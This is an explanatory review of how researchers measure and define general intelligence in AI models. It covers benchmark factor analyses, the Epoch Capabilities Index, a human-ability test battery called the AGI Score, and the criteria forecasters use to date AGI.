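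| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |

A general factor summarises only the tests that went into it. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of picture puzzles, each showing a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the model had to choose the figure that completes the pattern. Scores on these puzzles correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49 per cent of the puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28 per cent, while people solve about 81 per cent.

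Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading the images. On similar puzzles made of character strings, GPT-5 scored 54 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a small group of people. Ten models are too few for a precise correlation, and the combined score from this and two other psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. But if picture puzzles had made up half the benchmarks in the main analysis, one factor might well have explained much less than 75 per cent.

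### Could the factor appear without a shared ability?

Release date alone can produce a strong factor. Suppose half the models in a sample come from 2023 and average 40 per cent on each of five benchmarks, and the other half come from 2025 and average 80 per cent. Within each year, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. When we pool the two years, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.8, and the first principal component, which mostly reflects release year, accounts for 84 per cent of the variance.

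Krakauer tested how much this matters, using 19 models that had results on five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. He then subtracted the trend, so that each score showed how much better or worse a model did than expected for its release date. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So the improvement in newer models does not fully explain the general factor.

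Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals and tend to inherit the originals' strengths and weaknesses, so a hundred such versions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent models. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason, while Kearns kept nearly every model on a leaderboard that covered 4,576 models but only 64 architectures.

Developers also know which benchmarks people look at. If one company trains its model on problems like those in all the popular tests and another does not, the first company's model will score higher on all of them. A general factor calculated from those scores would partly measure preparation for the tests. Nobody has worked out how much of the general factor comes from such preparation, because companies rarely publish enough about their training data.

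### Separating size from ability

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. People usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies mainly reflected model size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, for example, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

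To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that includes detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, so size explains some of the positive manifold but leaves most of it unexplained.

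Kearns then compared several factor models. In the simplest, which used raw scores and ignored size, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. Size explained 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. The preferred model included size as an influence on each ability and transformed the scores, because benchmark results usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near chance and near 100 per cent. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and that size explains it best.

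Another result in the thesis undermines this conclusion. Kearns also tried a version with transformed scores but no term for size, and its three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor disappeared there too, so the size term cannot have been what removed it, and transforming the scores seems to have been enough.

Three large factors also don't rule out a general one. Kearns's method allows the factors to be correlated, and they probably are, because all three rise with model size. In people, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge are distinct but correlated too, and psychologists use *g* to account for those correlations.

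The new factors may still be useful. The largest has most to do with simple counting and parsing, another with tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the smallest of the three with following several steps in order. Kearns used factors from 18 tasks to predict how the best models would do on the remaining one. These predictions were better than those from principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks and had a lower average squared error (1.16 compared with 1.47), but this difference was not statistically significant.

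Even a perfect correction for size would be hard to interpret. Size might improve each skill separately, or it might improve some general capacity, such as the ability to pick up patterns from text, which then improves every skill. In the second case, subtracting the effect of size would remove part of the ability we wanted to measure. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of what goes into a model, since a small model with good training data can beat an older one many times its size.

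### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor, which he calls *G* in machines, rose while developers were all building larger versions of much the same system and fell when they began to specialise. If he is right, a single score has become a worse summary of what models can do.

His data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Most of the analysis uses the 19 models with results on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. According to the paper's summary, all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks are positive. They range from 0.42 to 0.96. The main text once mistakenly attributes these 28 correlations to six benchmarks, which have only 15 pairs. The 15 correlations among those six are also positive, although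 the one between programming and a harder test of general knowledge is only 0.04.

The summary also gives the fall in *G* as 90 to 77 per cent. But the 90 per cent is for all 19 models, so it includes the effect of newer models being better at everything, while the 77 per cent is for seven models released within six months of one another. A fair comparison, between two groups of models from different periods, gives a slightly larger fall, from 92 to 77 per cent.

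| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| All models, after subtracting the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The last row is weak evidence of a further fall because it rests on only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled scores for seven models on four benchmarks, the first component still accounted for at least 64 per cent of the variance about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. He describes a possible second factor in this period, which separates mathematics and graduate-level science from the other subjects, but the four benchmarks in that analysis do not include the graduate-level science benchmark. He accepts that the data cannot confirm a second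 factor.

The tests with shuffled scores show that each group of seven models has a general factor, but they do not show that the two factors differ in strength. Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 77 per cent to specialisation. He mentions models trained specifically for programming and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text.

A narrower range of overall ability would have the same effect. Suppose that in the earlier group, nine tenths of the variance in each benchmark's scores comes from overall ability and one tenth is specific to the benchmark. The correlations between benchmarks are then 0.9, and with five benchmarks the first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance. If the later models are only half as spread out in overall ability and the benchmark-specific variance stays the same, the correlations fall to about 0.69 and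 the first component's share to about 75 per cent, although no model has become more specialised.

Something like this could easily have happened, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and good models' scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark. Psychologists see the same effect in people. If a university admits only students with high test scores, the correlations between tests are weaker among its students than in the general population.

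Krakauer also claims to find specialisation underneath *G*. When he removes the first component from the scores of all 19 models, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that improving in one area makes a model worse in another. But the first component is close to a model's average over the five benchmarks, so what remains is roughly how far each score lies above or below that average. These differences have to add up to about zero. If they vary equally on all five benchmarks, their average correlation must be −0.25, even if improving in one skill never made a model worse in another.

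Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at carrying out routine steps. However, the pattern is not stable. The correlation between mathematics and science drops from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two periods, and with seven models in each, it is hard to tell a real change from chance.

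Krakauer considers a change in the weights that make up *G* his most important result. When he adds the models in order of release, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, rotates the first component by 6.4 degrees, while most other models rotate it by one to three. He suggests that models had begun to use tools such as code interpreters for routine work, so *G* came to depend more on knowledge. But the shift depends heavily on one model, and he acknowledges that the benchmarks were designed to test models without tools. He also points out that the programming benchmark has a weight of only 0.20 in a set of six benchmarks, compared with 0.45 in the set of five. That difference need not reflect a change over time, because the larger set adds another test of knowledge and has complete results for only nine models.

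Haznitrama and colleagues find a single factor, so their results don't suggest that *G* has split into several. They have far more models, and their benchmarks include newer tests of programming and tool use, where one might expect specialisation to show. But their figure, like Krakauer's 90 per cent, comes from pooling models without subtracting the trend over time. Settling the question would require many unrelated models from each period, all tested on benchmarks that none of them had nearly mastered.

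### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Despite these uncertainties, a single score for general capability is convenient. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which forecasters use to follow progress. A simple average of benchmark results would not work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Old models have no scores on new tests, and developers stop reporting old tests once they become too easy. A model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than one tested only on hard ones.

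Epoch solves this with a method from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have answered different questions. In Kearns's account of the theory, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability, on the question's difficulty and on how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. Epoch treats whole benchmarks in much the same way. In its simplest form, the expected score is

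expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known results. The values of *C* are the index.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and *a* is 0.1 for both.

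| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |

A model that has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 73 per cent gets the same index score, 150, as a model that has taken only the hard one and scored 27 per cent. The two can be compared because other models have taken both benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder one is than the other. Overlapping benchmarks also make it possible to compare the models of 2026 with models from years earlier, even if no single test suits both.

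The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so it makes no sense to say that a model at 150 is 25 per cent more capable than one at 120. Differences between scores mean more, since on a benchmark where *a* is 0.1, a rise of ten points always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. But that multiplier is the same at every level because of the curve Epoch chose, and a different curve could fit the same results and make progress look faster or slower in some years.

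The method also assumes that capability has one dimension. Every curve rises with the index, so the formula predicts that a model with a higher index will do better on every benchmark. Suppose one model scores 73 per cent on a programming benchmark and 27 per cent on picture puzzles, and another model does the reverse. If the benchmarks are equally difficult and their curves are equally steep, both models get the same index, and the formula predicts 50 per cent for both on each benchmark. All four predictions are wrong by 23 points, and the index does not show the main difference between the models.

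The factor studies partly support this assumption, since one factor explains most of the variance on the benchmarks that developers usually report. But the procedure would give each model a single number even if scores on the benchmarks were only weakly correlated, so the existence of the index is not evidence for a general ability. The number also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes, since a skill counts for more if many of them test it.

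## Can a battery of human abilities tell how general a machine is?

Psychologists who assess people usually report a profile, with a separate level for each of several abilities, and not just a single number like the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 a large group of researchers proposed doing this for machines, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities.

### Three levels of ability

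CHC theory arranges mental abilities in three levels. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. The second level has about ten broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, about 70 in total. For example, remembering the gist of a story and remembering a list of words are separate narrow abilities within long-term memory.

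The hierarchy summarises a century of factor analysis. People who are good at recalling one list tend to be good at recalling another and, somewhat less reliably, at recalling stories. The tests that correlate most strongly define the narrow abilities, and the weaker correlations between those abilities define the levels above.

Test designers can use CHC theory as a checklist to see whether a new test covers every broad ability. A psychologist can then use the results to tell a child who reasons poorly from one who reasons well but works slowly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the 2000s the designers of almost all major individually administered intelligence tests had moved towards the theory.

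### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult, meaning that its abilities are at least as broad and as strong. To measure both, they score a system on ten abilities from CHC theory, with up to 10 points for each. The total, called the AGI Score, runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

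| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in US college-level school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch and listen for items that repeat after two steps | 2 | 4 |
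| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close browser tabs quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

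GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they don't claim to know which matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests predict results on other mental tests well, which would be a reason to give them more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

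The points for each ability come from smaller tests, many of which have a pass mark. On Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns in shapes, a model earns nothing if it does worse than the average person, half the points if it does better, and all of them if it reaches the top 10 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of these puzzles and present each both as pictures and in words.

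Because of the pass marks, a zero doesn't mean that a model has none of the ability. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, which requires more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it scored 70.8 per cent on part of one of them, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, compared with 43.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.9 per cent for people. A model earns 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions on a factual test called SimpleQA. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent. A model that cut this to 6 per cent would be far more reliable but would still earn none of these points.

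The pass marks also make 100 per cent hard for a person to reach. Few graduates could solve competition geometry problems, do multivariable calculus and also finish in the top tenth on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents mastery of all these areas, not just a college degree. GPT-5 earned 57 per cent of the available points, but they don't report how a group of adults did on the whole battery, so a typical well-educated adult's score is unknown.

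The battery describes tasks, gives examples and names some benchmarks, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model with the best material available. This makes the battery harder to train for, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent score is therefore for a model from August 2025, and newer models may well score higher.

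### Memory that lasts until next week

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. In these tests, the model learns something, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a cipher with an invented name. It then has to use it in a new session, after 48 hours or a week's worth of other experiences, without outside tools such as internet search. Given a list of 10 to 20 words, it should recall at least 90 per cent and add hardly any that weren't on it.

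People do some of this without effort, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Within a session they can draw on a very long text, so users paste in everything the model needs to know. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

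Developers can also attach a separate memory that saves notes from one session and looks them up in the next. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system built on a small open model with 20 billion parameters. On a benchmark of long conversation histories, the system did better than the same model reading the entire history, and matched or beat two other memory systems that used the much stronger GPT-4o. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports scores of up to 97.4 per cent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 for models that keep a record of the game and write programs to analyse it.

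Such additions don't always help. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on long tasks with and without a memory scratchpad. None did better with it, and six did worse, including Kimi K2.5, whose score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. So giving a model a scratchpad doesn't necessarily give it a good memory.

Whether the notebook should count depends on the question. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know what the model itself can do, and don't consider looking things up in a database a substitute for memory. Someone choosing an assistant for a six-month project would care only whether the whole system remembers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a system's "cognitive endowment", which a CHC battery measures, and how independently the system works once deployed. The paper also suggests a finer test of memory, which would give a system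 facts over several days and plot how quickly it forgot them, so that a system below the pass mark could still get partial credit.

### What averaging hides

Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its average is 72 per cent, the same as a system that scores 72 per cent on all ten. If the missing ability is long-term memory, the first system would be much less useful than the second in a job that took longer than a day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent could still have "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

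The two systems have different geometric means, which we find by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. The first system gets zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, while the second still gets 72 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds on this idea, using a family of averages that includes both kinds. For *n* scores *s*, the average is

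*M*(*p*) = ((1/*n*) × Σ *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and when *p* is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Scores of 80 and 20 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 40 and a harmonic mean of 32. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

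| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher here than in the original paper. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. But the formula is undefined for a score of zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The reported results match a value of one millionth of full marks, and they are sensitive to this choice. If a zero counted as 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would be about 39 per cent and the coherence-based measure about 36 per cent.

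Fourati also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent for memory storage. The ordinary average rises by only three points, while the coherence-based measure more than doubles, to about 55 per cent. This would be reasonable if poor memory limited every other ability, but a zero for any other ability would lower the score in much the same way. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing, which would make the geometric mean zero, although blindness does not prevent general intelligence.

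Strict averages also depend heavily on how the abilities are divided. If we combine memory storage and retrieval into a single ability, GPT-5 scores 20 per cent on it. Its ordinary average over the resulting nine abilities is 61 per cent, close to what it was before, but its geometric mean rises from zero to 54 per cent. Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes geometric means of the smaller tests within each ability, GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from 60 per cent to nearly zero. Many of the zeros on these smaller tests are missed pass marks, so this method treats falling short of a human standard as having no ability at all.

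Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers can raise or lower everyone's percentage by choosing easier or harder puzzles. Fourati's better argument is that an average shouldn't hide a serious weakness, but a published profile reveals such a weakness without anyone having to choose *p*. Fourati also applies the measure to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but only on 17 other benchmarks, so those results don't update the AGI Score.

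### Equal scores, different abilities

Every way of combining the scores assumes that each test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. A test has it if individuals with the same ability are equally likely to get a given score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, model)

An arithmetic test written in English violates the condition if some test-takers can't read English, because they may be good at arithmetic and still score badly.

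With language models, the error can go in either direction. A score can overstate a model's ability to reason if the model recalls answers that a person would have to work out. Suppose a person works out the answers to 60 of 100 published puzzles. A model remembers 40 of the answers from its training data and works out 20 of the other 60. Both score 60, but on 100 new puzzles the person would get about 60 right and the model about 33.

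A test can also underestimate a model's ability. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they read a description of the puzzle than when they see the picture. They also describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but the models did much worse. In both cases, the low scores seem to come mainly from poor visual perception.

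Hendrycks and colleagues present Raven's matrices in both forms, keep their test sets private, and advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. These precautions help with memorised answers, but a machine's success can mean something different from a person's even when it hasn't memorised the answer. Repeating a short list of words tests the limits of a person's working memory, whereas a language model can look back at the list, so its success is weak evidence of how it would cope with harder tasks that strain a person's memory.

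To test for invariance, psychologists usually give the same battery to many members of both groups and check whether the tests form the same clusters and whether the same items are hard for both. The AGI Score has results from only two models, which is too few for this test. The closest evidence is Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 language models, in which the CHC categories did not fit well. The benchmarks they used weren't designed as CHC tests, so the poor fit is a reason to doubt invariance but doesn't disprove it.

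### A claim of incompatibility

In November 2025, Reddy went much further and claimed in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that CHC tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Reddy gave models questions on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. The study lists nine models, but one appears twice, and the results cover eight.

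Reddy marked the answers in two ways. One gave a point only if the response exactly matched the expected answer. In the other, a language model judged whether the response contained the right idea. Over 1,800 evaluations, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175. Reddy takes this as evidence that human tests cannot measure these systems.

But a disagreement between two marking methods is mainly evidence about the methods. In Reddy's example, a model asked for the capital of France replies with a full sentence that names Paris, and exact matching gives it zero, as it would a person who replied the same way.

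The knowledge results look like an error. In the tables, every model scored 100 per cent on knowledge by exact matching but only 25 to 62 per cent from the judge, though an answer identical to the correct one should satisfy a judge looking for the right idea. The tables also contradict the Paris example and the study's summary, which puts exact-match accuracy on knowledge close to zero. Without the knowledge questions, the two methods agree better, with correlations of 0.69 for reasoning and about 0.35 for the other two subjects. The judge's instructions, as printed, award full marks to both correct and incorrect answers.

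The study's IQ figures are no more reliable. One formula gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest IQ of the eight models, 121, and the other gives it the second lowest, 81. Reddy also calculates that the chance of eight models all getting perfect scores on 50 knowledge questions is about 1 in 10^120, assuming that each model answers by tossing a coin. Models that knew the answers would all get perfect scores, and so would any models marked by a faulty program.

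Reddy also presents as a theorem the causal claim that any general factor in language models depends on correlations in their training data, their architecture, their sensitivity to prompts and the way they split text into pieces, and that it shares no causes with human *g*. Reddy doesn't derive this claim from any assumptions, and none of the experiments tests it. It may be false, since people also learn related subjects together, which could contribute to the correlations between their scores.

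### Using people as the yardstick

Reddy concludes that asking whether machines match human intelligence is meaningless. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the opposite view, that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and so the natural place to look for its parts. Khoja and Hiscott add, on practical grounds, that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive need a common standard to compare their estimates. A list of what people can do is a sensible place to start if the question is whether machines can do the same.

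This reply works best when we care about the task itself. To find out whether a system can transcribe a noisy recording as accurately as a person, we can compare their errors without asking whether it hears as people do. Similarly, a model that cannot answer questions about Monday's story on Wednesday lacks an ability that people have. Invariance becomes important when we use a test to predict something else, as when we expect good judgement in an unfamiliar job because of a high score on pattern puzzles. Batteries of human tests were useful for such predictions about people because psychologists checked the predictions, and nobody has done the equivalent for the AGI Score.

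The battery could also miss something that people take for granted. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* describes a model that made a change on request and then, when asked whether the change was a good idea, said it was not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful, and suggests that models may lack something that no current definition names. One anecdote can't establish that, but test designers have had little reason to test for abilities that nearly every adult has.

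Even a perfect human battery could not rank all possible minds. Its scores stop at 100 per cent, so it cannot distinguish two systems that both pass everything, and it does not measure abilities that people don't have. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, and their examples are in English and often American. These limits matter little for finding out which human abilities a machine still lacks, but they mean the AGI Score cannot be the general scale of intelligence that Legg and Hutter wanted.

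## How do forecasts of AGI use these definitions?

The formula for universal intelligence cannot settle whether a forecast of AGI has come true, because no computer can evaluate it. A battery of psychometric tests without fixed questions cannot settle it either. Forecasters therefore replace the definition with a resolution criterion, such as passing certain exams or doing certain jobs better than people, and their choice of criterion can change the forecast date by decades.

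### Goertzel's survey of 2009

Goertzel made this replacement himself. In March 2009 he, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and eight did research in companies or independent organisations. The other two were an administrator and a patent attorney.

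They did not ask when a machine would achieve complex goals in complex environments. They asked when AI would reach four milestones:

- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight years old
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond the human level.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for AI passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Respondents' answers changed by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion of extra funding.

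The participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another said a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. If the milestones were points on one scale of intelligence, experts could disagree about the dates but should have agreed on the order. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also stress the strong disagreement about both the dates and the order in the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?*

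People who attend a conference on AGI probably take the idea more seriously than most AI researchers do. At a 2006 conference, pollsters asked academics when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said "never". They were more pessimistic than the 2009 participants, but they were also answering a harder question, so the two polls cannot show how much of the gap came from the people rather than the wording.

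### Muehlhauser's four tests

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, replied to the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss. He quoted Goertzel's phrase, in a version that adds "using limited computational resources", and then listed four tests in what seemed to him increasing order of difficulty:

- In a version of the Turing test based on the Loebner Prize, a program has to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and pictures.
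- In Goertzel's coffee test, a robot enters an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee.
- In Goertzel's robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as people and earns a degree.
- In the employment test, which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed, AI programs must be able to do economically important jobs.

Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test. He suggested listing important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a lorry driver's licence. He conceded that this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams. Nilsson had first required AI to actually do the jobs, but then required only the ability to do them, because many of today's jobs will disappear.

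Muehlhauser also imagined a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs into one system. More hardware would improve many of its skills at once, so its scores on different tasks would rise and fall together, much as people's do. He said it would not have general intelligence, because it couldn't necessarily solve unfamiliar problems or carry what it learned from one field to another. But if its builders knew the list in advance, a bundle with one program per job could pass the vocational exams and qualify as AGI under the employment test, even though Muehlhauser's own concept excludes it.

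Muehlhauser knew that criteria had failed this way before. In 1958, almost forty years before Deep Blue's victory, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Muehlhauser thought that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built one partly by mapping nearly every road in advance.

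### The criteria that forecasters use now

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two popular questions about AGI. One of its users, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- get at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret
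- beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria from a question on another site, requires the system to pass four tests. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which judges actively try to expose the machine and participants can exchange images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robot hardware, and solve 90 per cent of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt. On a broad collection of exam questions, it must average 90 per cent and score at least 75 per cent in every subject.

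| Median date on Metaculus | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI system | October 2027 | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| General AI system | June 2033 | October 2032 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the weaker system moved ten months later, while the date for the stronger one moved eight months earlier. The dates would be unlikely to move in opposite directions if the two systems were points on one scale of progress. The weaker system's date depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests. The Loebner competition no longer takes place, and AI companies have little commercial reason to master an Atari game from 1984. The middle half of the forecasts for October 2026 began on 23 September, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system exists but nobody has proved it, and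 others may not have updated an old forecast.

Requiring AI to pass every test also makes the forecast date later, because the date then depends on whichever test AI passes last. If a system had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four tests by 2028, and the chances were independent, it would have a 41 per cent chance of passing all four by then.

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, uses a criterion closer to Nilsson's. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can, without help, do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the next survey, which researchers answered in December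 2024, it was 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

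In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' figures were 80 per cent and 2047. People often quote 2050 without the assumption, but multiplying the experts' figures gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts put 75 per cent of the conditional probability before 2065, which gives about a 60 per cent chance by then, so their unconditional median would be in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different answers.

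If a panel decides whether AGI exists, nobody has to test every occupation, but the forecast is then about what panellists will believe. If every panellist expects 30 per cent of the others to say that AGI exists, none of them is predicting a majority or giving AGI a 30 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error about an earlier question of this kind. The wording of a criterion can also change. A footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

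The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to guess what it would do. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put his median forecast for the automated coder at mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030.

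By November the project had shortened its forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its new forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Such a system could presumably also replace the programmers. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

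| Milestone | Forecasters | When they answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI system | Users of a forecasting site | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| General AI system | Users of a forecasting site | October 2026 | November 2030 |
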